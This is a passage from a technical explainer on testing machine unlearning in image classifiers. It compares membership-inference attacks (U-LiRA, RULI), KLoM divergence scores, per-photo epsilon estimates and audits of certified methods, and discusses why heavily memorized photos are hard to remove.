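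Before unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA both had an accuracy above 78%. After unlearning with SCRUB and l1-sparse, the two best methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times larger. For example, if the population attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. A reader who saw only the population attack's result might therefore think the photos were more thoroughly forgotten than they were. The population attack also performed much worse than U-LiRA on the language model PaLM 2.

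The absolute numbers would probably be lower on better classifiers. These were only 73% accurate on new photos, partly because Hayes and colleagues trained them on half the data and without distorted copies of the photos, to match earlier unlearning experiments. Models trained this way overfit and are easier to attack. On CIFAR-10 models that were about 90% accurate, Carlini and colleagues had guessed membership correctly only 63.8% of the time with LiRA. The comparison between the two attacks should be more reliable, since both were tested on the same models.

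A third possibility is that the photo was in the training data and nobody asked to remove it. Hayes and colleagues added a group of shadow models for this case and picked the most likely of the three explanations. Accuracy did not fall, because photos in the retain set were easy to recognize. Most of the mistakes came from mixing up forgotten photos and photos the model had never seen.

### A never-seen photo in an unlearned model

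In 2025, Naderloui and colleagues pointed out a problem with step 2 of U-LiRA. That step uses models that have never gone through unlearning, but the model under test always has, whether or not this photo was in the forget set. Unlearning changes parameters that the model uses for every photo, so it can change the model's confidence even on photos that were never in the training data.

Suppose a photo's logit follows $N(0,1)$ in retrained models and $N(-1,1)$ in unlearned models that trained on the photo. U-LiRA would report a difference. But if unlearning also lowers the logits of similar photos by 1, the photo's logit would follow $N(-1,1)$ even in an unlearned model that had never trained on it. Someone who sees only the unlearned model then can't tell whether the photo was in the training data. Removal can also be detectable when the photo's logit matches retraining. This happens if the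 logit follows $N(0,1)$ after the photo is unlearned, but would have followed $N(-1,1)$ in an unlearned model that had never trained on the photo.

RULI, the per-example attack that Naderloui and colleagues used to test the four methods on vulnerable photos, therefore measures privacy leakage and efficacy separately. Privacy leakage is whether someone with access to the unlearned model can distinguish a photo it unlearned from one it never trained on. Efficacy, their term for closeness to retraining, is whether the unlearned model's outputs on an unlearned photo match those of a model that never trained on that photo and never went through unlearning.

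They define the tests as games between a challenger, who trains and unlearns a model, and an adversary, who has to guess what happened to a photo:

- **Game 1** is the usual membership test for unlearning, on photos that the challenger picks at random.
- **Game 2** measures privacy leakage on hard cases. The adversary chooses a set of target photos in advance, and the challenger unlearns those that were in the training data. The adversary must then distinguish an unlearned target from one that was never in the data.
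- **Game 3** measures closeness to retraining. If the photo is an unlearned target, the adversary gets the unlearned model's output. If the photo was never in the training data, the adversary gets the original model's output instead.

A company could use Game 3 to check its own unlearning method, but a real attacker could not play it, because they would see only the model after unlearning. The reference is not quite a retrained model, because the original model trained on the other photos in the forget set, though never on the photo in question.

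To play these games, RULI collects the outputs of shadow models on each photo in several conditions. "Unlearned" means that the model trained on the photo and then unlearned it along with others. "Held out" means that the model never trained on the photo but did unlearn other photos. "Out" means that it never trained on the photo and nobody applied unlearning at all. With $o_U$ for the output of the unlearned model and $o_T$ for the output that the adversary gets in Game 3, the two likelihood ratios are

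$$\Lambda=\frac{p(o_U\mid\text{unlearned})}{p(o_U\mid\text{held out})}\qquad\qquad\Psi=\frac{p(o_T\mid\text{unlearned})}{p(o_T\mid\text{out})}$$

where $\Lambda$ measures privacy leakage and $\Psi$ closeness to retraining. Each shadow model serves many photos at once. A third of the targets stay in the model, a third are unlearned and a third are held out, and the groups then swap roles. With 90 shadow models, every target has 30 outputs in each role.

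Naderloui and colleagues plotted the held-out and out distributions of 12 random photos from one class to check whether the two differ in practice. They differed clearly for all 12 photos under l1-sparse, GA+ and NegGrad+, but looked alike under actual retraining. The sample is small, but it shows that the two distributions are not interchangeable as references.

The objection applies more to U-LiRA's published algorithm than to its main experiment. In that experiment, Hayes and colleagues took both groups of shadow models from the 10,240 that had gone through unlearning, so the models never trained on a given photo had still unlearned 200 others. Their CIFAR-10 results are therefore closer to a measurement of privacy leakage as RULI defines it.

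### Outputs with two peaks

RULI also drops the assumption that outputs follow a Gaussian distribution. It uses kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump at each recorded output and adds up the bumps, so the curve can have any shape.

The shape of the output distribution matters because an unlearning method might over-forget a photo in some runs and under-forget it in others. The outputs then have two peaks, one on either side of the target, and a Gaussian fitted to them has its highest point in between, where there may be hardly any outputs. Hayes and colleagues constructed such a case, with nearly the same mean and variance as the outputs of models that never saw the example. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time with Gaussians and nearly 80% of the time with kernel density estimates. For a real CIFAR-10 photo with a skewed distribution after unlearning, the figures were 50.1%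 and 55.6%, so the Gaussian version would have judged the photo indistinguishable from one the model had never seen.

Kernel estimates, though, contain little information about rare outputs, because thirty values are too few to show what happens once in a thousand runs. Carlini and colleagues chose Gaussians partly for this reason. A careful tester might therefore run both versions and use the more successful one, provided they check it on models they did not use to choose it.

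### Which photos to test

The choice of photos mattered more than the choice of attack. Naderloui and colleagues first ran ordinary LiRA on CIFAR-10 with 256 shadow models to find hard cases. They classed 627 of the 25,000 training photos as highly memorized, or vulnerable. On another 16,586, the attack did barely better than chance. A random forget set of 200 photos would contain only about five vulnerable ones.

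They then compared RULI with their own implementation of U-LiRA on random photos from one class and on vulnerable photos mixed with protected ones. The table shows privacy leakage, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | Photos tested | SCRUB: attack accuracy | SCRUB: detected at 1% false positives | l1-sparse: attack accuracy | l1-sparse: detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, one class | 53.75% | 1.13% | 50.2% | 0.5% |
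| U-LiRA | Vulnerable | 62.8% | 8.6% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| RULI | Random, one class | 53.32% | 1.7% | 51.73% | 1.37% |
| RULI | Vulnerable | 65.5% | 11.8% | 54.4% | 1.4% |

After unlearning with SCRUB, the U-LiRA attack had a detection rate of 1.13% on random photos and 8.6% on vulnerable ones. Using the RULI attack instead raised the rate on random photos to only 1.7%. After unlearning with l1-sparse, RULI was no better than U-LiRA at detecting vulnerable photos.

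l1-sparse did worse than SCRUB on RULI's second question. In Game 3, on the mixed targets, the adversary guessed correctly 81.1% of the time for l1-sparse and 67.4% for SCRUB. So although l1-sparse leaked less about its forgotten photos, it was further from a retrained model. A test that treats leakage and distance from retraining as the same thing could not have found this difference.

U-LiRA and RULI both take a lot of compute. For 1,200 target photos and 30 unlearned shadow models per photo, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much compute as training one shadow model, and RULI 36 times. RULI saves compute by rotating a fixed set of targets through the same models, while U-LiRA needs around 40 unlearning runs for each trained model. The figure of 36 may be too low for the experiments they ran, though. They report that each shadow model takes 1.2 times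 as long as in LiRA, so 90 of them would take about 108 times as long as training one. Finding the vulnerable photos took another 256 models. This is practical for small classifiers, which took Carlini and colleagues about six minutes each to train in 2021, but larger models need more compute.

### What a fail means

If an attack reliably distinguishes unlearned photos from never-seen ones, the unlearning method has failed. This result doesn't show whether the method forgot too little or too much about a photo, so the tester has to check which shadow models are more confident on it, those that unlearned it or those that never saw it.

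An attacker who wants to know whether a stranger's photo was in the training data also has to consider how likely that was before seeing the model's output. The 73% in the worked case was based on even odds. If only one candidate photo in 100 had been in the training data, the same output would raise the probability from 1% to 2.7%. Jebreel and colleagues measured this effect for ordinary membership inference on CIFAR-10 classifiers with strong protection against overfitting, using thresholds learned from shadow models. On average, 91% of the photos that LiRA flagged were members when members made up 10% of the candidates, and 67% were when members made up 1%. The starting probability matters less for testing an unlearning method, since the tester already knows which photos were in the data and only wants to know whether the outputs still differ.

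The false-positive rate can also differ widely between photos, even when it is 1% across all of them. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that using one likelihood-ratio threshold for every photo gives each photo a different false-positive rate. In the worked case, flagging every ratio above 2.7 would wrongly flag 6.7% of models that never saw the photo. If the unlearned models followed $N(4,1)$ instead, the same threshold would wrongly flag 1.2%.

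A version of LiRA that trains all its shadow models without the photo avoids this problem. Its score is the share of such models expected to have lower confidence on the photo than the model under test. A threshold of 0.99 therefore gives a 1% false positive rate for every photo, as long as the Gaussian fits. For unlearning, the tester would also have to look for unusually low scores, or the test would miss over-forgotten photos.

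Jälkö and colleagues also found that shadow models can make an attack look too successful. Models trained on overlapping halves of one dataset resemble each other more than models trained on independent data, so their outputs vary too little and the two groups look too well separated. When each model trains on half the available data, the measured variance can be as little as half the true variance. If the true variances in the worked case were 1, the AUC would then appear to be 97.7% instead of 92.1%. The error is smaller if much of the variation comes from the randomness of training, which the overlap does not reduce. This error applies to attackers who don't know the rest of the training data. A company testing the removal of a photo from its own data can avoid it by training every shadow model on that data, with and without the photo.

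### What a pass means

A failed attack is little evidence that a photo was removed if the attack is weak or the photos tested are easy to forget. When tested on SCRUB, an attack detected 1.13% of random photos, barely above the 1% expected from guessing, but it detected 8.6% of the vulnerable ones.

A model can also pass because the attack makes the wrong assumptions about its outputs, as in the two-peaked example. Hayes and colleagues note that this could be deliberate, because it is easy to give any model two-peaked outputs without retraining it. An operator who knew that the tester would fit Gaussians could therefore pass the test without removing anything.

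Finally, these attacks use only the model's confidence in one label. A model could pass and its parameters could still contain information about the photo, like the linear model whose non-zero weight revealed a feature that had occurred in only one training example. That information might help someone who can download the model, but not someone who can only query it for predictions.

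## How can the remaining difference be put into a number?

An attack that is right 60% of the time shows that unlearning left some trace, but that accuracy depends on both the strength of the attack and the size of the trace. A tester can also compare the two sets of outputs directly. Georgiev and colleagues did this in 2024 with a score called KLoM (KL divergence of margins) to evaluate their own unlearning method, datamodel matching.

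### KLoM

A classifier's margin on a photo measures how strongly it favours the photo's label over the other labels. To compute KLoM for one photo, a tester trains many models without the forget set and records each model's margin on the photo. The tester then trains as many models on all the data, applies the unlearning method to each, and records those margins too. After sorting the margins into bins, the tester computes

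$$\mathrm{KLoM}=\sum_b P(b)\,\log\frac{P(b)}{Q(b)}$$

where $P(b)$ is the share of retrained models whose margin falls in bin $b$, and $Q(b)$ is the share of unlearned models. This sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero only if the two are identical.

Suppose both sets of margins are Gaussian with a variance of 1, and their means differ by $d$. The divergence is then $d^2/2$, so a shift of 0.2 gives 0.02 and a shift of 2 gives 2. Because the shift is squared, over-forgetting and under-forgetting by the same amount give the same divergence, and the tester has to look at the means to see which happened. A wrong spread also raises the divergence. If the means agree but the unlearned margins have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the divergence is about 0.65.

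Georgiev and colleagues used 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models, limited their margins to between −100 and 100, and sorted the margins into 20 bins. If a bin contained margins from only one group, they gave the other group a share of 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero. This caps the score at about 12 and makes small scores unreliable. If one of the 100 retrained margins lands in a bin with no unlearned margins, that bin alone adds 0.01 × log(0.01/0.00001), or about 0.07, which is more than three times the true divergence for a shift of 0.2. With 100 models and narrow enough bins, a tester could detect a shift of 2 but not one of 0.2.

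Each photo gets its own score, so a tester can see whether a method does poorly in general or only on a few photos. In their main comparison, Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile of the scores for the forget set, the retain set and new photos, along with the average of the three. The 95th percentile can reveal a small group of badly handled photos that a mean could hide, but it doesn't show how badly the method handles the worst 5%.

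It is less clear what counts as a good score. In one comparison, Georgiev and colleagues treated scores below 6 as reasonable, but they call this threshold arbitrary. For Gaussians with a variance of 1, a score of 6 corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 3.5, and a tester could then tell an unlearned model from a retrained one 96% of the time from a single margin. Even so, earlier gradient-based methods often scored worse overall than the unchanged original model.

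### Passing by ruining the model

An unlearning method can pass U-LiRA by ruining the model. Suppose it turns every classifier into one that guesses at random, or one whose margin is 7 on every photo. In the main U-LiRA experiment, both groups of shadow models had gone through unlearning, so their outputs on forgotten and never-seen photos would be the same. An attack that then answers "unlearned" every time is right about the forgotten photos and wrong about the never-seen ones, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as after a perfect removal. KLoM would be high, because it compares the ruined model with retrained models, whose margins are not all 7.

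Georgiev and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. When they raised the learning rate of gradient ascent, U-LiRA's accuracy fell to about 50%, while the model's accuracy on new photos dropped by 20%.

They also point out that a model with a low KLoM must be about as accurate as the retrained models, since its outputs match theirs. But the lowest KLoM among several settings may still be high. For one forget set of 500 photos, they picked the gradient ascent settings with the best 99th-percentile KLoM on the forget set, and the resulting model was 10.92% accurate on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gets 10%. A tester therefore also needs the scores on retained and new photos, even when the question is about a forgotten one.

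### An epsilon for each photo

KLoM can't be compared with a promised $\varepsilon$ because it is not on the same scale as the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition of unlearning. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) describe a score that can be. They organized the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where 1,121 teams submitted methods in late 2023 for removing some people's photos from a model that estimates age from a face. For each entry, the organizers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones and estimated a separate $\varepsilon$ for every forgotten photo.

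The measurement starts with the logit of each model's confidence on the photo. A decision rule uses this number to label the model "unlearned" or "retrained". A false positive is an unlearned model that the rule labels "retrained", and a false negative is a retrained model that it labels "unlearned".

Take a rule with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, and let $\delta=0$. It labels 80% of the retrained models "retrained", but only 10% of the unlearned ones, so this result is eight times as common after retraining. The definition allows a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which means that $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\log 8$, or about 2.08. The rule also labels 90% of unlearned models and 20% of retrained models "unlearned", a factor of 4.5, but this requires an $\varepsilon$ of only 1.50. The larger value counts. In general, with FPR and FNR for the two error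 rates,

$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

A rule that guesses at random has error rates that add up to 1, which gives an $\hat\varepsilon$ of 0.

Triantafillou and colleagues tried many rules on each photo and kept the highest $\hat\varepsilon$, since unlearning should withstand the strongest attack. Some rules split the logits at a single threshold. Because one threshold did not separate some of the distributions well, other rules used two and assigned everything between them to whichever group had the sharper peak. If a rule made no errors, they set $\hat\varepsilon$ to infinity. If only one of its error rates was zero, they discarded the rule because they assumed they had too few models to measure that rate.

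The estimate can be too low or too high. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so no finite $\hat\varepsilon$ can exceed $\log 511$, or about 6.2. But picking the best of many rules on the same models can inflate the estimate by chance. If four retrained models and one unlearned model happen to lie beyond some threshold, the formula gives $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The organizers checked for this kind of overfitting and found that the ranking of the methods stayed the same, but a stable ranking doesn't show that the value for one photo is accurate.

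To save compute, the competition's organizers also started all 512 unlearning runs from the same original model. When they later repeated the evaluation with many original models, one of the top entries, which used little randomness of its own, scored higher. The ranking was otherwise stable.

### From many epsilons to one score

The competition needed one number per entry, so the organizers sorted the photos' $\hat\varepsilon$ values into bins 0.5 wide and gave each photo points that halved from one bin to the next. If $n_i$ is the bin of photo $i$, counting from 1, then

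$$\text{forgetting quality}=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\frac{2}{2^{n_i}}$$

A photo with $\hat\varepsilon$ below 0.5 is given one point, and the photo with $\hat\varepsilon$ of 2.08 is given a sixteenth. The final score is the average of these points multiplied by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to the retrained model's, on the retain set and on new photos.

Averaging loses most of the benefit of a separate $\varepsilon$ for each photo. Suppose one method leaves all 100 forgotten photos with an $\hat\varepsilon$ of 0.6. Each photo scores half a point, so forgetting quality is 0.5. Another method brings 90 photos below 0.5 but leaves the other ten perfectly distinguishable, yet its forgetting quality is 0.9. The score also barely distinguishes a large $\hat\varepsilon$ from an infinite one, since an $\hat\varepsilon$ of 4 gets 1/256 of a point and an infinite one gets nothing.

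Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the highest $\hat\varepsilon$ in the forget set instead. They decided against it because many methods looked alike in the worst case, which made them hard to rank, and because they worried that it would be too pessimistic. That is a sensible choice for a competition, but the pooled score doesn't show differences that would matter to someone with a hard-to-forget photo. In the distributions they plotted, one top entry, called Forget, left very few photos with values above 4, while other top entries left more.

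Researchers still use the pooled score. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, used it as part of their evidence that examples with little influence on a model can be left out of the forget set. The score is not well suited to checking this claim for individual examples. If 1% of the forget set went from perfectly forgotten to perfectly detectable, forgetting quality would fall by only 0.01.

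### Auditing with random batches

A method is called certified if it comes with a proof of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning. The guarantee is still worth testing, because the proof can contain a mistake or rest on an assumption that doesn't hold for the model. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo published such a test in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (July 2026). They compute a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence, rather than an estimate of $\varepsilon$ itself.

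The auditor sets aside a pool of training data and divides it into batches, which can be as small as one photo. Each run then has four steps:

1. Choose half of the batches at random and add them to the retain set.
2. Train a model on this data, then unlearn the chosen batches.
3. From the unlearned model's outputs, guess which batches it trained on and which it never saw. The auditor may skip uncertain batches but must make equal numbers of both guesses.
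4. Count the correct guesses.

The auditor first does other runs with known choices to learn what the outputs look like in each case, much as in LiRA. The auditor also knows the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data.

If unlearning were perfect, the unlearned model would contain no information about the choice, and half of the guesses would be correct on average. A small $\varepsilon$ allows slightly more. Every unlearned model must be within $\varepsilon$ of a model that saw only the retain set, so the models from any two choices can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. When $\delta=0$ and there are $M$ equally likely choices, it follows that

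$$\Pr[\text{all guesses correct}]\le\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+M-1}$$

Six batches can be split in half in 20 ways. If $\varepsilon$ were 1, the auditor could identify the right split at most 28% of the time, so succeeding in nearly all of many runs would rule out that value. Sarmasarkar and colleagues derive similar limits for partly correct guesses. They report the largest $\varepsilon$ under which a result this good would have at most a 5% chance.

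### Certified and heuristic methods

The tests covered four heuristic methods, which have no valid guarantee for neural networks. The datasets were CIFAR-100, with a pool of 4,500 photos in batches of one, and the text of Shakespeare's plays, with the lines spoken by 33 characters divided into 400 batches. The table shows the lower bounds on $\varepsilon$.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random pool | CIFAR-100, pool mostly from separate classes | Shakespeare |
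|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then further training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Alternating descent and ascent | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.2 to 14.4 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The ranges cover different settings of the same method. Bounds above 50 are common on CIFAR-100, but none of the Shakespeare bounds exceeds 17.

The Hessian-based update uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the parameters would change without the forget set, then adds random noise. Its proof holds only for convex losses, which have no separate minima. Neural network losses aren't convex, and the method had the highest bound of all the methods. More noise lowered the bound from 142.5 to 28.5 and then to 0.2, while accuracy on new photos fell from 51% to 42% and then to 19%.

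Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tested two certified methods whose proofs do cover neural networks, on CIFAR-100 only. One, from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, repeatedly shrinks the parameters and adds noise before training further on the retain set. Its lower bound was about 0, even with settings that guaranteed only an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000. The other, rewind-to-delete, returns to a saved copy of the model from earlier in training, continues training without the forget set, and adds noise at the end. Its bounds were also small, but its guarantee requires a form of training that produced a model with only about 4% accuracy, so there may have been little to forget.

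Sarmasarkar and colleagues call this a sharp separation between certified and heuristic methods, but part of it probably comes from differences in the tests. For the certified methods, they divided the pool into six batches of 750 photos. With 20 possible splits and 100 runs, the formula gives a bound of only about 3.2 even if every guess is correct, so these methods could not have received a bound of 80 however badly they performed. For the heuristic methods, batch size greatly affected the results. The highest bound for gradient ascent was 90 with single photos and 1.3 with batches of 500. They used large batches for the certified methods because the added noise leaves too weak a signal in small ones. That supports the view that certified methods leak less, but the two sets of bounds can't be compared directly.

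### What a bound can refute

A lower bound can disprove a guarantee but can't confirm one. If a method has a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 5$ and the audit finds a bound of 0, the true value could still be 3 or 30, and a better audit might find it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues examined this gap on simple convex problems. For two mechanisms each certified at an $\varepsilon$ of 5, an audit that only had to distinguish two kinds of model gave bounds of 0.29 and 1.45. Either the guarantees were loose or the audit was weak, and the bounds alone don't show which.

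The main audit assumes that $\delta=0$, but certified methods usually promise a small positive $\delta$, which allows rare exceptions. Even a high bound may therefore not refute their guarantees. Sarmasarkar and colleagues extended their theorem to cover a positive $\delta$, but with thousands of batches the extended theorem becomes useless even when $\delta$ is $10^{-10}$.

Like U-LiRA, the audit can also miss damage that is the same in every model. It compares unlearned models only with one another, so a method that ruins them all in the same way would get a bound of 0. The Hessian-based update came close to this when heavy noise lowered both its bound and its accuracy, damage that KLoM would have detected.

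### What a bound of 80 means for one photo

The bound of 80 is large ($e^{80}$ is about $10^{35}$) because this $\varepsilon$ describes the removal of 2,250 photos at once, and small leaks from many photos add up. In the CIFAR-100 tests, the auditor made 3,000 guesses per run, and by the formula, only about two thirds of them have to be correct to give a bound of 80. For a single photo, a rule that is wrong a third of the time in both directions gives a competition-style $\hat\varepsilon$ of $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

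The auditor's two-thirds accuracy is also an average. The auditor might have a two-thirds chance of being right about each photo, or might always be right about a third of the photos and do no better than chance on the rest. Both cases would give about the same bound, because the audit counts correct guesses without recording which photos they were about.

Recording them would be easy, but each heuristic bound is based on ten runs, which are too few to judge a single photo. If an auditor guessed at random on all 4,500 photos in every run, about four photos would have ten correct guesses out of ten. To get a bound for one particular photo, an auditor would have to choose that photo in advance and repeat the training and unlearning many more times.

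## Why do heavily memorized examples resist removal?

By the end of training, a model may be 99% confident in the labels of both the typical cat and the cat labelled "chair". If models retrained without them are 98% confident in the first label and 5% confident in the second, unlearning has to raise the loss from 0.01 to 0.02 on the typical photo and from 0.01 to 3.0 on the mislabelled one. A heavily memorized example therefore starts much further from its target loss than an unmemorized one.

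The memorization score measures how much a model's output on an example depends on having trained on that example, so removing a high-scoring example requires a large change in the output. An example with copies in the retain set has a low score, because models trained without it still learn from the copies, so repetition is a separate problem. Needing a large change doesn't guarantee a bad result, since an unlearning method could in principle change the output on every example by exactly the right amount.

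### Forget sets sorted by memorization

Zhao and colleagues tested in 2024 whether existing methods do this. From 45,000 training photos in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they built three forget sets of 3,000 photos: those with the lowest memorization scores, those with scores closest to 0.5, and those with the highest. They ran unlearning methods on each set and combined three accuracy gaps into a "tug-of-war" score,

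$$\mathrm{ToW}=(1-g_F)(1-g_R)(1-g_T)$$

where $g_F$, $g_R$ and $g_T$ are the absolute differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set, the retain set and new photos. A perfect match scores 1.

Before unlearning, the original model scored 0.988 on the least memorized CIFAR-10 photos, 0.723 on the middle set and 0.231 on the most memorized. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 0.983, 0.516 and 0.026. These scores measure only the starting distance. The next table shows accuracy on the forget set after unlearning.

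| Model | CIFAR-10, least memorized | CIFAR-10, most memorized | CIFAR-100, least memorized | CIFAR-100, most memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.7% | 23.4% | 99.9% | 2.6% |
| Further training on the retain set | 99.2% | 45.8% | 99.9% | 12.3% |
| l1-sparse | 98.7% | 55.6% | 98.1% | 15.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.2% | 85.1% | 90.6% | 62.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 98.3% | 48.4% | 99.6% | 5.6% |
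| SCRUB | 99.9% | 44.2% | 99.9% | 40.9% |
| Influence unlearning | 100% | 74.6% | 99.9% | 85.4% |
| Random labels | 86.7% | 22.7% | 98.1% | 39.8% |
| SalUn | 81.3% | 32.3% | 99.9% | 33.6% |

Influence unlearning estimates how the parameters would differ without the forget set and changes them accordingly. The random-label method trains the model on wrong labels for the photos in the forget set, and SalUn does the same but changes only the parameters that matter most for those photos.

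On the least memorized CIFAR-10 photos, the six methods that don't relabel ended within 1.4 percentage points of the retrained model's accuracy. On the most memorized photos, they ended 21 to 62 points above it. They still changed many of the model's answers on these photos. For example, further training on only the retain set lowered accuracy from 100% to 45.8%, compared with 23.4% for the retrained model.

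The two relabelling methods had a better ToW on the most memorized CIFAR-10 photos than on the least memorized. They lower accuracy on all photos, which brings the most memorized ones closer to their low target accuracy but moves the least memorized ones away from their high target. This reversal did not appear on CIFAR-100, where SalUn's ToW fell from 0.96 on the least memorized photos to 0.54 on the most memorized.

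Most of the figures are averages of three runs, and some are imprecise. The 95% interval around l1-sparse's 55.6%, for example, extends 16 points either way. Zhao and colleagues tuned each method for the best ToW on each forget set, which requires a retrained model for comparison. An operator without one would probably get worse results.

High memorization scores correlate with large remaining gaps, but the most memorized photos also tend to be mislabelled or atypical, and either property might make them hard to remove. A cleaner test would label randomly chosen photos wrongly in some training runs and correctly in others, so that the same photo was heavily memorized in only some runs.

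### Overlap with the retained photos

Zhao and colleagues name a second cause of difficulty, which they call entanglement. If a forgotten photo and a retained one look alike to the model, a change that removes the first may also damage the second. They measured this on embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each photo just before its final layer. With $\phi_i$ for the embedding of photo $i$, and $\mu_R$, $\mu_F$ and $\mu$ for the average embeddings of the retain set, the forget set and all the training data, the entanglement score is

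$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_F-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

The overlap score is high when both sets are widely spread and their centres are close together. Ranking the photos by distance from $\mu$ produced forget sets with low, medium and high scores, and every method had a lower ToW on the high-overlap set than on the low-overlap one. For NegGrad+ on CIFAR-10, ToW fell from 0.94 to 0.80.

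But ToW also fell for the original model, from 0.94 to 0.76, and that model had undergone no unlearning that could have damaged its performance on retained photos. The high-overlap photos started further from their targets, and their average memorization score was 0.39, compared with 0.08 for the low-overlap photos. Zhao and colleagues treat overlap and memorization as distinct because each overlap set includes photos with the full range of memorization scores, but the averages still differ. To isolate the effect of overlap, they would have had to vary it while keeping memorization constant.

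Overlap doesn't explain the memorization results. Of the three CIFAR-10 sets sorted by memorization, the most memorized had the lowest entanglement score but was still the hardest for most methods to unlearn.

SalUn's results also don't fit the proposed mechanism. Zhao and colleagues suspected that teaching the model a wrong label for one photo spreads the error to its neighbours in the retain set. On CIFAR-10, however, SalUn's accuracy on the retain set rose from 91% to almost 100% as overlap increased. Its ToW was low because its accuracy on the forget set was 41%, compared with 77% for the retrained model.

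### One update for photos with different targets

Gradient-based methods don't calculate a separate change to the model for each forgotten photo. For a batch of $B$ photos, gradient ascent changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on photo $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Like the objectives of the other methods, this formula contains no targets. When a model has a confidence of $p$ in a label, the gradient of the loss with respect to that label's output is $-(1-p)$, which is −0.01 for both the typical cat and the mislabelled one. All the photos also share one learning rate and one number of steps. If each step raised both losses by 0.01, the typical cat would reach its target after one step and the mislabelled one after 299. Any stopping point would be wrong for at least one of them.

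Naderloui and colleagues suspect this averaging explains a pattern in their CIFAR-10 results. They unlearned vulnerable photos either alone or with an equal number of protected ones. The table shows how many of the unlearned photos their per-example attack detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Method | Random photos | Vulnerable photos, removed alone | Vulnerable photos, removed with protected ones |
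|---|---|---|---|
| l1-sparse | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 5% | 8.53% |
| GA+ | 7% | 6% | 22.75% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 21% | 18.48% |

With GA+, the attack detected about as many vulnerable photos as random ones when the forget set contained only vulnerable photos. It detected almost four times as many vulnerable photos when the forget set also contained protected ones. So a high memorization score did not by itself make removal fail for these photos.

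Unlike the other methods, NegGrad+ leaked slightly more when the forget set contained only the vulnerable photos. Its accuracy on that set also differed from the retrained model's by 43.5 points, so Naderloui and colleagues may not have found settings that worked for it. Each figure in the table comes from a single run.

The pattern could also come from tuning, since each method was tuned separately for each forget set to match the retrained model's accuracy. When all the forgotten photos are vulnerable, accuracy on the forget set measures only the photos under attack. In a mixed set, it averages over vulnerable and protected photos, so a method can match the retrained model's accuracy by forgetting too little about the vulnerable photos and too much about the protected ones. The mixed set therefore changed both the tuning target and the contents of each batch.

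In a more direct test of batching, Naderloui and colleagues sorted the forget set by memorization, so that each batch contained photos memorized to a similar degree. The attack then detected 3% of the vulnerable photos after SCRUB, compared with 8.53% in the main experiment and an average of 11.8% over ten runs. This is the best evidence that averaging within batches causes some of the leakage, but it covers only one method.

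Other results fit the explanation less well. If averaging drowns out the vulnerable photos, the problem should get worse as they become rarer. But when Naderloui and colleagues reduced them to 5% of the forget set and adjusted SCRUB's settings, the detection rate was 8.7%, close to the rate for the even mix. In a larger model trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photos in 200 classes, SCRUB leaked about as much when the forget set contained only vulnerable photos (11.7%) as when it also contained others (10.9%).

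### Photos near the decision boundary

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, give a more detailed account of why a uniform update fails. They divide the forget set by the original model's confidence. "Boundary" photos have low confidence, so a small change could move them into another class, and "normal" photos have high confidence. Their argument has three steps:

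1. Low confidence means a large gradient, so boundary photos dominate the averaged update.
2. The average doesn't point in the best direction for any single boundary photo, and the operator has to keep the learning rate small to protect the retain set. Boundary photos therefore remain under-forgotten.
3. Normal photos have almost no gradient of their own, but the update moves the parameters anyway. The change is large enough to push these photos out of the flat region where their loss was low, so they end up over-forgotten.

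Li and colleagues state as a theorem that boundary photos are more memorized, but this follows almost directly from their definition. They define a photo's memorization as the estimated change in the parameters if the photo were removed, then treat this change as proportional to the size of the photo's gradient.

The claim can fail in both directions when memorization is measured by Feldman's score. The cat labelled "chair" has a score of 0.94, but it would count as a normal photo if the model were 99% confident in the "chair" label. For a blurred photo, the model might have 50% confidence in the label whether or not it trained on that photo. The photo would count as a boundary photo and have a large gradient, but the model would have almost nothing to forget.

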